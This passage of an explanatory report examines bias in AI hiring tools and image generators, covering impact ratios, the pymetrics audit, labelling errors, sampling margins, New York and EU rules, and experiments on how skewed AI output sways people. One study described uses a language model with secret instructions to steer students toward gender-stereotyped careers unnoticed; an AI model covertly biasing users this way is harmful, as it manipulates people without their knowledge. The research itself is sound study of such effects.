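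By this standard, the differences in An and colleagues' experiment are mild. If 35% of white men reach a score of 80, the impact ratio of Black men to Black women is about 0.92. The models Rozado tested chose men 43.1% of the time and women 56.9%, a ratio of 0.76, which is below the threshold. But they had to choose between a man and a woman, so each extra woman chosen meant one fewer man, and even a modest preference produces a low ratio.

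The 4.8-point gap in the PNAS study would be large enough for a warning if fewer than 24% of the men pass, because the women's pass rate would then be less than 80% of the men's. If half of the men pass, 45.2% of the women do, and the ratio is 0.90. If only 20% of the men pass, 15.2% of the women do, and the ratio is 0.76. Employers with many applicants for each job often have to keep the pass rate at 24% or lower.

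The rule can also miss a bias completely if an auditor combines several jobs. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.75, for group B |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.67, for group A |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.00 |

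The combined figures look perfectly fair even though both jobs fail the rule and group B applicants are at a disadvantage for job 1. The PNAS study found that opposite biases cancelled out in the same way for men and women, and this also happens outside the laboratory.

### Four million real applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied the recommendations that real applicants received from pymetrics, which screens applicants for employers. The data covered 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

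Pymetrics assessed applicants with 12 or 16 online games instead of CVs. The games measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scored each new applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5. Employers were unlikely to consider the others further.

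| Group | Share of applications recommended | Impact ratio, all positions combined | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

(The combined ratios follow from the recommendation rates.)

Every group passes the four-fifths rule when the positions are combined, as researchers from pymetrics had reported earlier. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, about one in ten had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black people, or 25.87% of all the applications they submitted. For Asian applicants the share was 14.74%.

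Testing hundreds of positions will make some look unfair by chance, so these figures include a correction. Without it, the share of positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants would be 17.6%. The researchers also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

The 25.87% is a share of applications, though Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary, gives it as a share of applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 30.70%. Neither figure is the share of people the software wrongly rejected. If the software had recommended every group for these positions at the rate of the most favoured group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have advanced.

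The games didn't ask for a name or mention race, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model. The remaining differences may have come from training the models on current employees. If most of those employees belong to one group, and that group plays some games slightly differently on average, a model can favour the group without any information about race, much as Amazon's program did with gender. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test where the differences came from.

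### What the pymetrics data can't settle

Only about 40% of the applicants stated their race. The researchers expect this led them to underestimate the problem, because they couldn't test positions where too few applicants did, or count affected applicants who hadn't. But people who state their race may differ from those who don't, which could shift the recommendation rates in either direction.

The data covers one company's games and ends in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, so it can't show how today's language models treat CVs. The adverse-impact results concern race, so they don't help resolve the conflicting findings on gender.

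The paper also lacks a comparison with human screeners for the same jobs. According to Stanford HAI's summary, hiring tools "increase racial bias", but showing this would require knowing whom the employers would have picked without the software. The paper cites a study in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That is lower than 10.6%, but the jobs, applicants and definitions of discrimination were too different for a meaningful comparison. Bommasani and colleagues also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job.

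A shared hiring tool can be worse than many separate recruiters with the same average bias, because it can reject the same person repeatedly. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so someone who scored low on one model was likely to score low on the next. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In the study of 83,000 invented applications, by contrast, the number of applicants rejected by every employer was about what independent decisions would produce.

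### Stereotypes about groups that don't exist

The skews in Amazon's program and perhaps in pymetrics' models came from past data about real people. A study from Princeton University and the University of Chicago, which Yildirim (2026) describes in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, found that language models can also form stereotypes without such data. The researchers had 15 models play a hiring game with candidates from four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The models assigned candidates to jobs and learned after each choice whether it had worked out. All candidates were equally likely to succeed in every job.

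Suppose a model hires a Tufa candidate as a doctor, and by bad luck the hire fails. It next hires an Aima candidate, who succeeds, and it keeps choosing Aima doctors. Because it never hires another Tufa doctor, it never gets evidence that the Tufa would have done just as well.

People who played the same game also formed such stereotypes, but the models' were stronger. OpenAI's o3 sorted the groups most sharply, and within a family of models, the newer and larger ones with better reasoning were generally more biased. The researchers suggest that a better model draws more precise conclusions from past results, including those due only to luck, and so has less reason to try something else.

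Balanced training data wouldn't prevent this, because the groups were new to the models. But the effect depends on feedback. A tool that scores each CV separately and gets no feedback on its earlier choices can't build up a stereotype this way, but an AI agent that hires repeatedly and records who succeeded could, especially if it gets results only for the people it chose.

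## How far can an audit's numbers be trusted?

An audit can usually establish that a large skew exists, but it seldom measures its size to within a few percentage points. Labelling errors and small samples can each change a figure by ten points or more, and the choice of official job category can change it by more than fifty.

### Software that labels gender

Auditors often have thousands of pictures to label, so most use software to label each person's apparent gender and race. If the software mislabels one group more often than another, its errors distort the result even when most of its labels are correct.

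In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and ran them through gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the company behind Face++. The highest error rate among the three classifiers was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

This formula gives the effect of such errors on an audit:

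measured share of women = true share × (1 − error rate for women) + (1 − true share) × error rate for men

Suppose half of the people in a set of pictures are women, and the software labels 35% of the women as men and 1% of the men as women. The audit would report that 33% of the people are women, a 17-point skew caused entirely by labelling errors.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. In August 2018, a follow-up test used the same portraits to measure the gap between each company's error rates for the groups its software labelled best and worst. The gap had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Megvii, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. The follow-up also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't tested. Amazon's software mislabelled 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither mislabelled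 any lighter-skinned men. Public criticism probably sped up the improvements, though nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's earlier error rates for comparison.

IBM's own test found an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17% in the follow-up. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. This left out the difficult pictures, and doing that makes almost any classifier look accurate.

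Official portraits are also easier to label than most pictures, because people face the camera in good light. When Feng and Shah compared five gender classifiers with human labels on Google's search results, they found only Amazon's acceptable. They rejected the other four, including Microsoft's and Megvii's despite their earlier upgrades. Microsoft later stopped letting new customers use its software to infer gender or age, starting on 21 June 2022, partly because others could misuse such predictions to discriminate, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*.

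Many recent audits instead use free programs, especially DeepFace and FairFace, whose accuracy depends heavily on the test pictures. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) cites 97% accuracy for DeepFace on gender, measured on a photograph collection called IMDB-WIKI. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepFace reached only 81% on another set of real faces, while FairFace reached 97% on the same set. For generated faces, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) reports 93% for DeepFace and more than 99% for FairFace.

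DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people in Gupta and Brown's 8,000 pictures as men. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), it correctly labelled at least 98.5% of generated men, but its accuracy on generated women varied widely with the prompt. So if half of the faces in the test where DeepFace was 81% accurate were women, it may have mislabelled about 37% of those women.

With errors that large, the true share of men in Gupta and Brown's pictures would be about 64%, still a clear majority. But for traditionally female occupations, the share would drop from 57.6% to about 33%. That is still more than men's 19% share of the workforce in those occupations, but the finding that most of these workers looked male would no longer hold.

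This is close to a worst case. One of the two researchers labelled a random sample of 50 pictures by eye and disagreed with DeepFace about two of them, whereas we would expect about seven with the error rates above. The male majority in traditionally female jobs is therefore probably real, but that conclusion depends on one person's check of 50 pictures.

Software that offers only "male" and "female" can't correctly label a person who is neither. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) notes that commercial classifiers perform even worse when a test includes more than two genders. This matters less in one respect for AI-generated people, because they have no gender identity that a label could get wrong.

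### Race or skin tone?

Race is harder to label than gender. *Unmasking LAION-5B* reports that FairFace labels race correctly for 93.7% of white faces and 75.4% of others, while DeepFace is correct for 68% of faces overall. Models that answer questions about pictures also mislabel race, and in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) they tended to label Latino faces as white or Indian.

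People find some of these distinctions difficult too. When Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to label faces, the participants identified white, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. The researchers therefore merged those three groups into "others" for their audit of image generators. This made the labels more reliable, but it means the audit can't show whether a generator leaves out one of the three.

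Auditors who use a skin-tone scale don't have to decide which group a person belongs to. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred a scale because people who identify as Black in the United States have many skin tones, and racial categories vary between countries and over time. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify how skin reacts to the sun. Three of its six types can apply to people seen as white, so it distinguishes darker skin tones only coarsely. The ten-step Monk scale, which several of the image audits used, covers darker tones better.

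How dark a person's skin looks in a picture depends partly on the lighting. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites experiments in which changes in lighting, camera and background shifted a person's apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. *TrueSkin* (2025) includes an image of a backlit person who looks darker than they are and another of a person whose face looks lighter because of strong reflections. Most of the large AI models in that study chose the correct skin-tone label from six options only 40% to 50% of the time, and their errors leaned towards lighter skin.

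Software can correct for some of this. Balestri's program for *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* used the brightest parts of the background to estimate the colour of the light, then corrected the whole picture for it. It measured only the skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, but it couldn't separate skin from blush.

If lighting makes everyone's skin look lighter by the same amount, a comparison between groups can still be right. Lighting that differs between the groups is a greater risk. For example, image generators gave people from high-income families lighter skin than people from low-income families, but some of that gap could come from the lighting if the generators also put wealthy people in brighter light.

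### How many pictures are enough?

A generator that draws women half the time won't draw exactly 50 women in every 100 pictures. The usual margin of error for a share is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p* is the measured share and *n* is the number of pictures. In about 95% of random samples, the measured share is within this distance of the true share.

| Pictures | Margin if half show women | Margin if 10% show women |
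| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 21.9 points | 13.1 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 2,000 | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pictures. Comparing two generators takes more pictures than measuring one, because both results vary. With 100 pictures from each and shares near 50%, the margin of error for the difference is about 14 percentage points.

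Gupta and Brown used 100 pictures for each occupation and model, but 16 of their 80 results were still too close to 50% to show whether men or women were the majority. They also ran a small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 with 20 pictures per occupation. In it, 35% of the nurses looked male, but with so few pictures the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 56%.

The formula fails for very lopsided results. If all 20 pictures show men, it gives a margin of error of zero, which would mean the generator never draws women. But a generator that draws women 10% of the time would still produce 20 men in a row in about one test out of eight.

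The margin of error also accounts only for chance. If the software misses a third of the women, labelling 10,000 pictures instead of 100 will narrow the margin but won't correct the undercount.

### Matching a prompt to an official job

Because "scientist" and "cleaner" each fit several official job categories, Gupta and Brown's results for them depend heavily on which category serves as the baseline:

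| Prompt | Women in the pictures | Comparison group | Women in that group | Shortfall of women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientist | 1–18% | Physicists | About 20% | 2–19 points |
| Scientist | 1–18% | All life, physical and social scientists | 48% | 30–47 points |
| Scientist | 1–18% | Psychologists | About 75% | 57–74 points |
| Cleaner | 8–20% | Janitors and building cleaners | About 29% | 9–21 points |
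| Cleaner | 8–20% | Both kinds of cleaner, weighted | 46% | 26–38 points |
| Cleaner | 8–20% | Maids and housekeepers | About 89% | 69–81 points |

(For the weighted group of cleaners, the paper gives a shortfall of 26 to 42 points, but its own percentages imply 26 to 38.)

Women are under-represented in every row, so the direction of the skew is fairly reliable, but its size depends on the comparison group. Measured against the broad official category, the skew for "scientist" is one of the largest in the study. If the generators mostly drew people in laboratories with physics equipment, the skew might be small when measured against physicists.

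Using an equal split as the baseline avoids the matching problem, but that choice also needs a reason. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of such audits, criticises automated audits for targeting equal shares without justifying it.

### How much does the wording matter?

The wording of a prompt sometimes changes an audit's result a great deal. OpenAI's image generator drew almost only men for "a human being" but mostly women for "someone". With 400 pictures for each prompt, that difference is too large to be due to chance.

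Gupta and Brown tried to measure this sensitivity to wording across many occupations. They used five prompts for each, such as "a photo of a surgeon", "a person working as a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon", and calculated the standard deviation of the share of men across the five. The average standard deviation rose from 9.6 percentage points for the oldest version of Stable Diffusion to 13.3 for the newest, which they interpret as growing sensitivity.

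Some of the measured sensitivity to wording is probably noise. Each wording had only 20 pictures, so men's share would vary between sets even if the wording made no difference. If the pictures are independent, the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points when men's true share is 50%, and about 5 when it is 95%. The newest version drew a more even mix of men and women for traditionally female jobs, so its score would rise somewhat by chance alone. The same effect could explain why these jobs seemed more sensitive to wording than traditionally male ones.

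Using several wordings makes a result less dependent on any single one, but measuring the effect of each takes far more than 20 pictures per wording.

### A test that doesn't name race

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proposes prompts that hint at race without naming it. The researchers asked three generators for "a person who works as", "a person from" or "a person with the last name", followed by an occupation, neighbourhood or surname. US courts and agencies already accept all three as indirect evidence in discrimination cases, and the census shows the racial mix for each.

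The researchers used 50 prompts of each type and generated 100 pictures per prompt. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each person's apparent race. They then calculated the distance between the pictures and the census:

distance = ½ × Σ |share in the pictures − share in the census|

The distance adds up differences across racial groups, much as Meta's measure for advertisements does across men and women. A distance of 0.3 means that 30% of the pictures would have to show someone from a different group to match the census. The average distance was 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Small differences between these scores mean little, because with only 100 pictures per prompt, even a generator that matched the census would score above zero by chance.

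Two generators with the same score can also have different faults, which the results for separate prompts help to reveal. Imagen drew too few Black people for every prompt where they were more than 5% of the real group, including "a person from Baltimore". Only 172 of its roughly 15,000 pictures showed someone whom Gemini labelled Black. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census partly because it drew many Asian people, including too many for "a CEO". Yet it also produced the widest range of skin tones and the darkest on average, so it might have ranked best in an audit of skin tone alone, even though it would have ranked last in one of race alone.

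The prompts don't name race, but the method still depends on racial labels for the pictures. Two of the researchers labelled 300 pictures to check Gemini's labels. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.79 between the two researchers and averaged 0.72 between each of them and Gemini. For the Hispanic label alone, a similar measure of agreement among all three was only 0.46, and more than half of the disagreements were over whether someone was Hispanic or white. The results for Hispanic people are therefore much less certain than those for Black people.

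### What else changes when gender changes?

To test models that interpret pictures, some auditors show them photographs of men and women, ask a question such as "Is this person selfish?", and compare how often the answer is yes for each group. A gap between the groups may not be due to gender alone, because the photographs also differ in other ways. Meister and colleagues found that backgrounds and objects can reveal a person's gender.

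Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, tested whether such details affect the scores. They altered the photographs in four widely used test sets by blurring the background, blacking out some objects, or changing the colours or brightness. People could still recognise the gender of the person shown, so a score that measured only the effect of gender should have stayed about the same.

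Scores changed by up to 175% for models that answer questions and up to 43% for versions of CLIP. Slightly blurring the background changed one model's score by 166% on one test set. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed the same model's scores by 20% on average. Changing the brightness, which is only weakly related to gender in most of these photographs, usually changed scores by less than 10%.

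These are relative changes, so the largest can sound more dramatic than they are. If a model's rate of "yes" answers was 1 percentage point higher for men and the gap grew to 2.75 points, that would be a 175% change. The researchers left out cases where the original gap was below half a point, but small gaps can still produce large percentages.

Bias scores still have meaning when details such as a photograph's background affect them. If a model underrates women because photographs of them more often show kitchens, users will still see women underrated. But the cause is how the model responds to kitchens, so changing how it responds to faces wouldn't help. Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each bias score with a measure of how much it changes when irrelevant details change.

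In CV experiments, researchers can change only the name, but a name can suggest age, religion, social class or country of birth as well as gender and race. Some names are also much rarer than others, which affected Wilson and Caliskan's CV rankings. If the names for one group are also rarer or more old-fashioned, researchers can't tell which difference the model responded to.

Names also differ in how strongly they suggest a group. In the experiment by Mucher and colleagues, all three generators came close to census figures for surnames closely tied to a national origin, such as Kim, Chen and Schmidt. For "Charles", a surname with a fairly high share of Black Americans, they drew too few Black people. A CV test that relied on names like Charles might find little racial bias only because the model didn't link the name to race.

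Stating an applicant's gender directly, rather than implying it with a name, is clearer but less realistic, since few applicants write "male" or "female" on a CV. It may also make the model's answers less biased than they would otherwise be. It is better to use many names per group, match them for how common they are and the age they suggest, and check that people associate each name with the intended group.

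### Audits required by law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit.

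These audits use real applicants rather than invented names, but the method of counting can still hide a gap. For tools that give scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but many employers interview far fewer than half of applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.85, which looks acceptable under the four-fifths rule. But if the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, it will interview about 11.7% of the first group and 8.3% of the second, a ratio of about 0.7.

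An audit can also combine data from several employers, which risks hiding gaps in individual jobs, as happened with the combined figures for pymetrics.

Few employers seem to publish audits. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace a human decision or substantially assist it, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a poor result also has a reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it, so the published ratios are probably better than those of hiring tools in general.

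Official checks have found few violations, perhaps because they weren't thorough. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city agency that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that selects or ranks job applicants as high-risk. Developers of this software will have to check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and employers will have to assign people to oversee its use. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Unlike the New York law, the Act doesn't require employers to publish impact ratios.

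## Do skewed results change what people believe and whom they choose?

In experiments, skewed results do change what people believe and whom they choose, but usually only slightly. The effect is larger when people know nothing else about a job, or when they have little besides an AI's advice to help them choose between equally good applicants. Researchers have almost always measured these effects within minutes of people seeing the results, and there is little evidence that they alter anyone's career.

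### Pictures and text

Kay and colleagues found that replacing a page of images of men with a page of images of women raised viewers' guesses of the share of women in an occupation by about seven percentage points. Metaxa and colleagues found that such pages also affect whether viewers expect to feel valued in the job. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues asked whether pictures have more influence than words.

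The researchers started with 3,495 names for kinds of people, such as "nurse" and "neighbour", and collected Google's top 100 pictures for each in August 2020. A category scored −1 if everyone pictured looked female and 1 if everyone looked male. For text, they used word embeddings trained on Google News, which covered 2,986 of the categories. Both leaned male on average, pictures (0.14) more than text (0.03).

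That comparison is less direct than it looks, because a picture score of 0.14 means that 57% of the people looked male, while a text score only measures how close a word is to male or female words. The researchers got the same result with other ways of scaling the text scores. The comparison with the workforce is easier to interpret. Across 685 occupations, men averaged 57.5% of the people in the pictures and 54% of US workers. The pictures were also closer than the text to what people already believed. They scored 0.025 more male than the views of 2,500 survey participants, while the text scored 0.084 more female.

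The experiment involved 423 US adults. One group googled 22 occupations in science, technology and the arts and uploaded a picture of each, another uploaded a written description of each from Google News, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, again from −1 to 1.

The picture group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from zero than either other group's. If the ratings were shares of men and women, that would be a difference of three percentage points. The gap was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which scored −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group. Reading the descriptions had no detectable effect compared with looking up apples, perhaps because many descriptions didn't mention gender.

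The experiment shows that pictures make people associate jobs more strongly with one gender. It doesn't show that their beliefs became less accurate, because a rating further from zero may be more or less accurate than one closer to zero.

Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group showed a stronger association than the control group, both immediately and three days later. The difference between the picture and text groups could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Researchers disagree about how reliable such tests are, and Guilbeault and colleagues call these results only suggestive. The test is the study's weakest measure, but it provides the best evidence that the effect lasts for days.

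### Younger women, older men

Pictures can also distort age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film site IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men on every platform, although working women and men in the United States have been about the same age since at least 2009. In sales, women were older than men in every year of workforce data examined, but men looked older than women in Google's images.

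Going by celebrities' real ages, the women pictured on IMDb were 6.5 years younger than the men. These pictures are accurate about the people in them, so the distortion comes from who becomes famous and gets photographed. The age gap was only slightly larger in high-status and well-paid occupations, with correlations of about 0.1.

In one experiment, 459 US adults googled pictures of either occupations or unrelated things, then estimated the average age of people in an occupation. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man.

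The pictures probably caused less than half of that gap. Participants chose which picture to upload, so someone who already thought of an occupation as young and female could pick a picture to match. The control group, who saw no pictures of occupations, also gave ages 2.15 years lower for occupations they considered female. A better estimate of the search's effect is 0.84 years, which is how much wider the gap was in the group that saw pictures, after accounting for differences between occupations and between participants.

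The evidence on hiring is weaker still. Control participants recommended hiring younger people for occupations they associated with women (the correlation between an occupation's association with men and its ideal hiring age was 0.58). They hadn't seen any pictures of the occupations, so the result shows a preference they already had, not one that Google caused.

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, shows the same bias. It wrote 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, half under women's names and half under men's. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, with graduation dates 1.3 years more recent and 0.9 years less experience.

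ChatGPT then scored the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants did better, and each extra year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, or a little over one point across thirty years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men.

### Hiring a peruker

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of 37 countries, then repeated the search in 52 countries three months later. The results showed more men in countries with greater gender inequality, as measured by an index of women's position in work, education, health and politics. Men made up about 90% of the people in the results for Hungary and Turkey, about half for Iceland and Finland, and about 30% for Belgium.

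The correlation was about 0.5 both times, so inequality accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation. This correlation can't show that inequality caused the results, since countries also differ in language and in the number of pictures they put online. In the 30 countries included in both rounds, the shares of men and women changed only slightly over three months.

To test the effect on viewers, the researchers showed 130 people in the United States pictures of four occupations that few Americans know: chandler, draper, peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Some pages showed nine men for every woman, as in the most unequal countries, and others showed equal numbers. Participants then said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job and chose between a male and a female applicant.

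After an evenly split page, 58% of answers named a woman as the more likely worker, compared with 31% after a page of mostly men. Participants were also about 24 percentage points more likely to hire the woman. Most of the change in belief came from the balanced pages, because people had already assumed that these workers were men and the mostly male pages barely changed that assumption. In another experiment with 137 people, pages with 70% women led participants to expect women in the job and to think that women were more likely to be hired.

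These effects are far larger than the one Kay and colleagues measured, probably because the participants had no other evidence. Someone who has never heard of a peruker can reasonably treat a page of pictures of perukers as evidence about who does the job. Most adults have already seen many chief executives in the news, so one more page of pictures should change their minds much less. The result may apply better to children, who are still learning what many jobs are.

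### A second and a half of AI-generated managers

Pictures from image generators can also influence people's judgements. In an experiment with 100 people reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants repeatedly saw six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers, 85% of them white men, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while another group looked at abstract patterns.

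The first group chose a white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In the other group, the share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The pictures therefore raised white men's share by six or seven percentage points. Asian women's share fell the most, by about three points, while white women's hardly changed.

Participants knew the pictures came from an AI, and they answered the same question immediately before and after seeing them. Some may have guessed what the researchers were testing. The researchers say they don't know how long the effect lasts.

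Alvero and colleagues found that unusually attractive AI-generated faces made participants less willing to interview ordinary-looking applicants.

### When an AI recommends the applicant

A hiring tool can influence a decision more directly, by recommending whom to choose. But in a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations that use such tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

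Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether that check works. They gave 528 US adults sets of five CVs and four minutes to choose three people to interview. In each set, two applicants were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, and one was clearly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control the level of bias. They based the moderate level on how three real embedding models ranked the CVs.

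For high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, the results were:

| Simulated advice | How often the advice favoured white men | How often participants did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white men | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against white men | 26% | 25% |
| Always for white men | 100% | 90% |
| Always against white men | 0% | 9% |

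Participants copied the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate, in either direction, and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the university, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." Even participants who rated the AI's advice as poor often followed it.

In the 90% figure, "favouring" white men means choosing both of them and one of the others, because participants who ignored the unqualified applicant had to choose two men from one group and one from the other. At that rate, about 95% of the white applicants and 55% of the others would get an interview. With moderate bias, the shares would be about 88% and 63%, an impact ratio of 0.71, which is still below the four-fifths threshold.

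The design also made the AI's advice easy to follow, because the four qualified CVs were about equally good and participants could take the suggestion without choosing a clearly weaker applicant. Similarly, a name could determine the choice when Rozado compared similar CVs. Most participants weren't experienced recruiters. Participants chose the unqualified applicant in 15% of the original trials, and the researchers left those trials out. All the applicants were men, so the experiment can't show how people respond to gender-biased advice.

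*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) tested gender stereotypes in four experiments, in which 782 people chose words to describe strangers' characters from their faces. Stereotyped suggestions from a supposed AI made the choices more stereotyped than before, and suggestions that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the pattern. In one experiment, participants took on about 46% of the bias in the stereotyped suggestions but only 29% of the bias in the reversed ones. They were especially reluctant to describe men with words usually associated with women.

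In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 university students write a career plan for an invented graduate. Each graduate's biography came in two versions, identical except that one described a man and the other a woman. Some students worked without AI, some used a language model with neutral instructions, and some used the same model with secret instructions to suggest stereotypically male or female careers.

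| Help with writing | Plans with a job typical of the graduate's gender |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Neutral AI | 16 of 41 (39%) |
| Deliberately biased AI | 30 of 42 (71%) |

The biased model also led students to write fewer sentences about women's independence and achievement, while descriptions of men stayed about the same. None of the 42 students who used it reported anything unusual about its suggestions. The test doesn't show that the students' own views changed, because they may have accepted suggestions just to finish the essay. The bias was also much stronger than a normal chatbot's is likely to be. The neutral model's users suggested typically male jobs for about 60% of both men and women, so they favoured those jobs regardless of the graduate's gender.

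People may also fail to notice more ordinary biases. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender bias in search results.

### Recruiters who didn't copy the AI

Professional recruiters with more choice may behave differently. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI suggested 100 people from a CV database. Recruiters could look at the list or skip it, and either way they could search for others themselves.

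The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 would mean that recruiters contacted women and men at the same rate, and a lower ratio means that they contacted women at a lower rate.

| Candidates | Ratio |
| --- | --- |
| The AI's top suggestions, if recruiters had contacted them all | 0.70 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
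| People contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – found in their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

The AI's suggestions were more skewed than the recruiters' choices, but recruiters who looked at the suggestions before searching contacted the most balanced groups of candidates. Kaya and Bogers think seeing the suggestions may have improved the later searches.

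The jobs themselves could also explain the difference. Recruiters decided when to skip the list, partly based on the vacancy's difficulty and industry. If they skipped it more often for jobs with few women applicants, the ratio without the list would be lower even if the list had no effect. The ratios also compare recruiters' choices with the whole database, not just the people qualified for each job. When the researchers compared candidates within executive management, recruiters contacted women at about 1.4 times the rate for men.

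The Danish results don't contradict the University of Washington's experiment, because the tasks were so different. Jobindex hid names, photographs and gender from recruiters, who typically contacted more than 20 people per vacancy and could look beyond the AI's list. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw five applicants whose race was stated or strongly implied, and had to pick three. Both studies show that "a human checks the results" can describe very different processes. A check is more likely to help if the person has time and can consider people the AI didn't suggest.

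### What the large effects have in common

| Study | Main effect | What else participants could rely on | Last measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guilbeault and colleagues, 2024 | Gender ratings 0.06 stronger, on a scale from −1 to 1 | Knowledge of mostly familiar jobs | Same session, plus an association test after three days |
| Guilbeault and colleagues, 2025 | Gap in age estimates 0.84 years wider | Knowledge of the same jobs | Same session |
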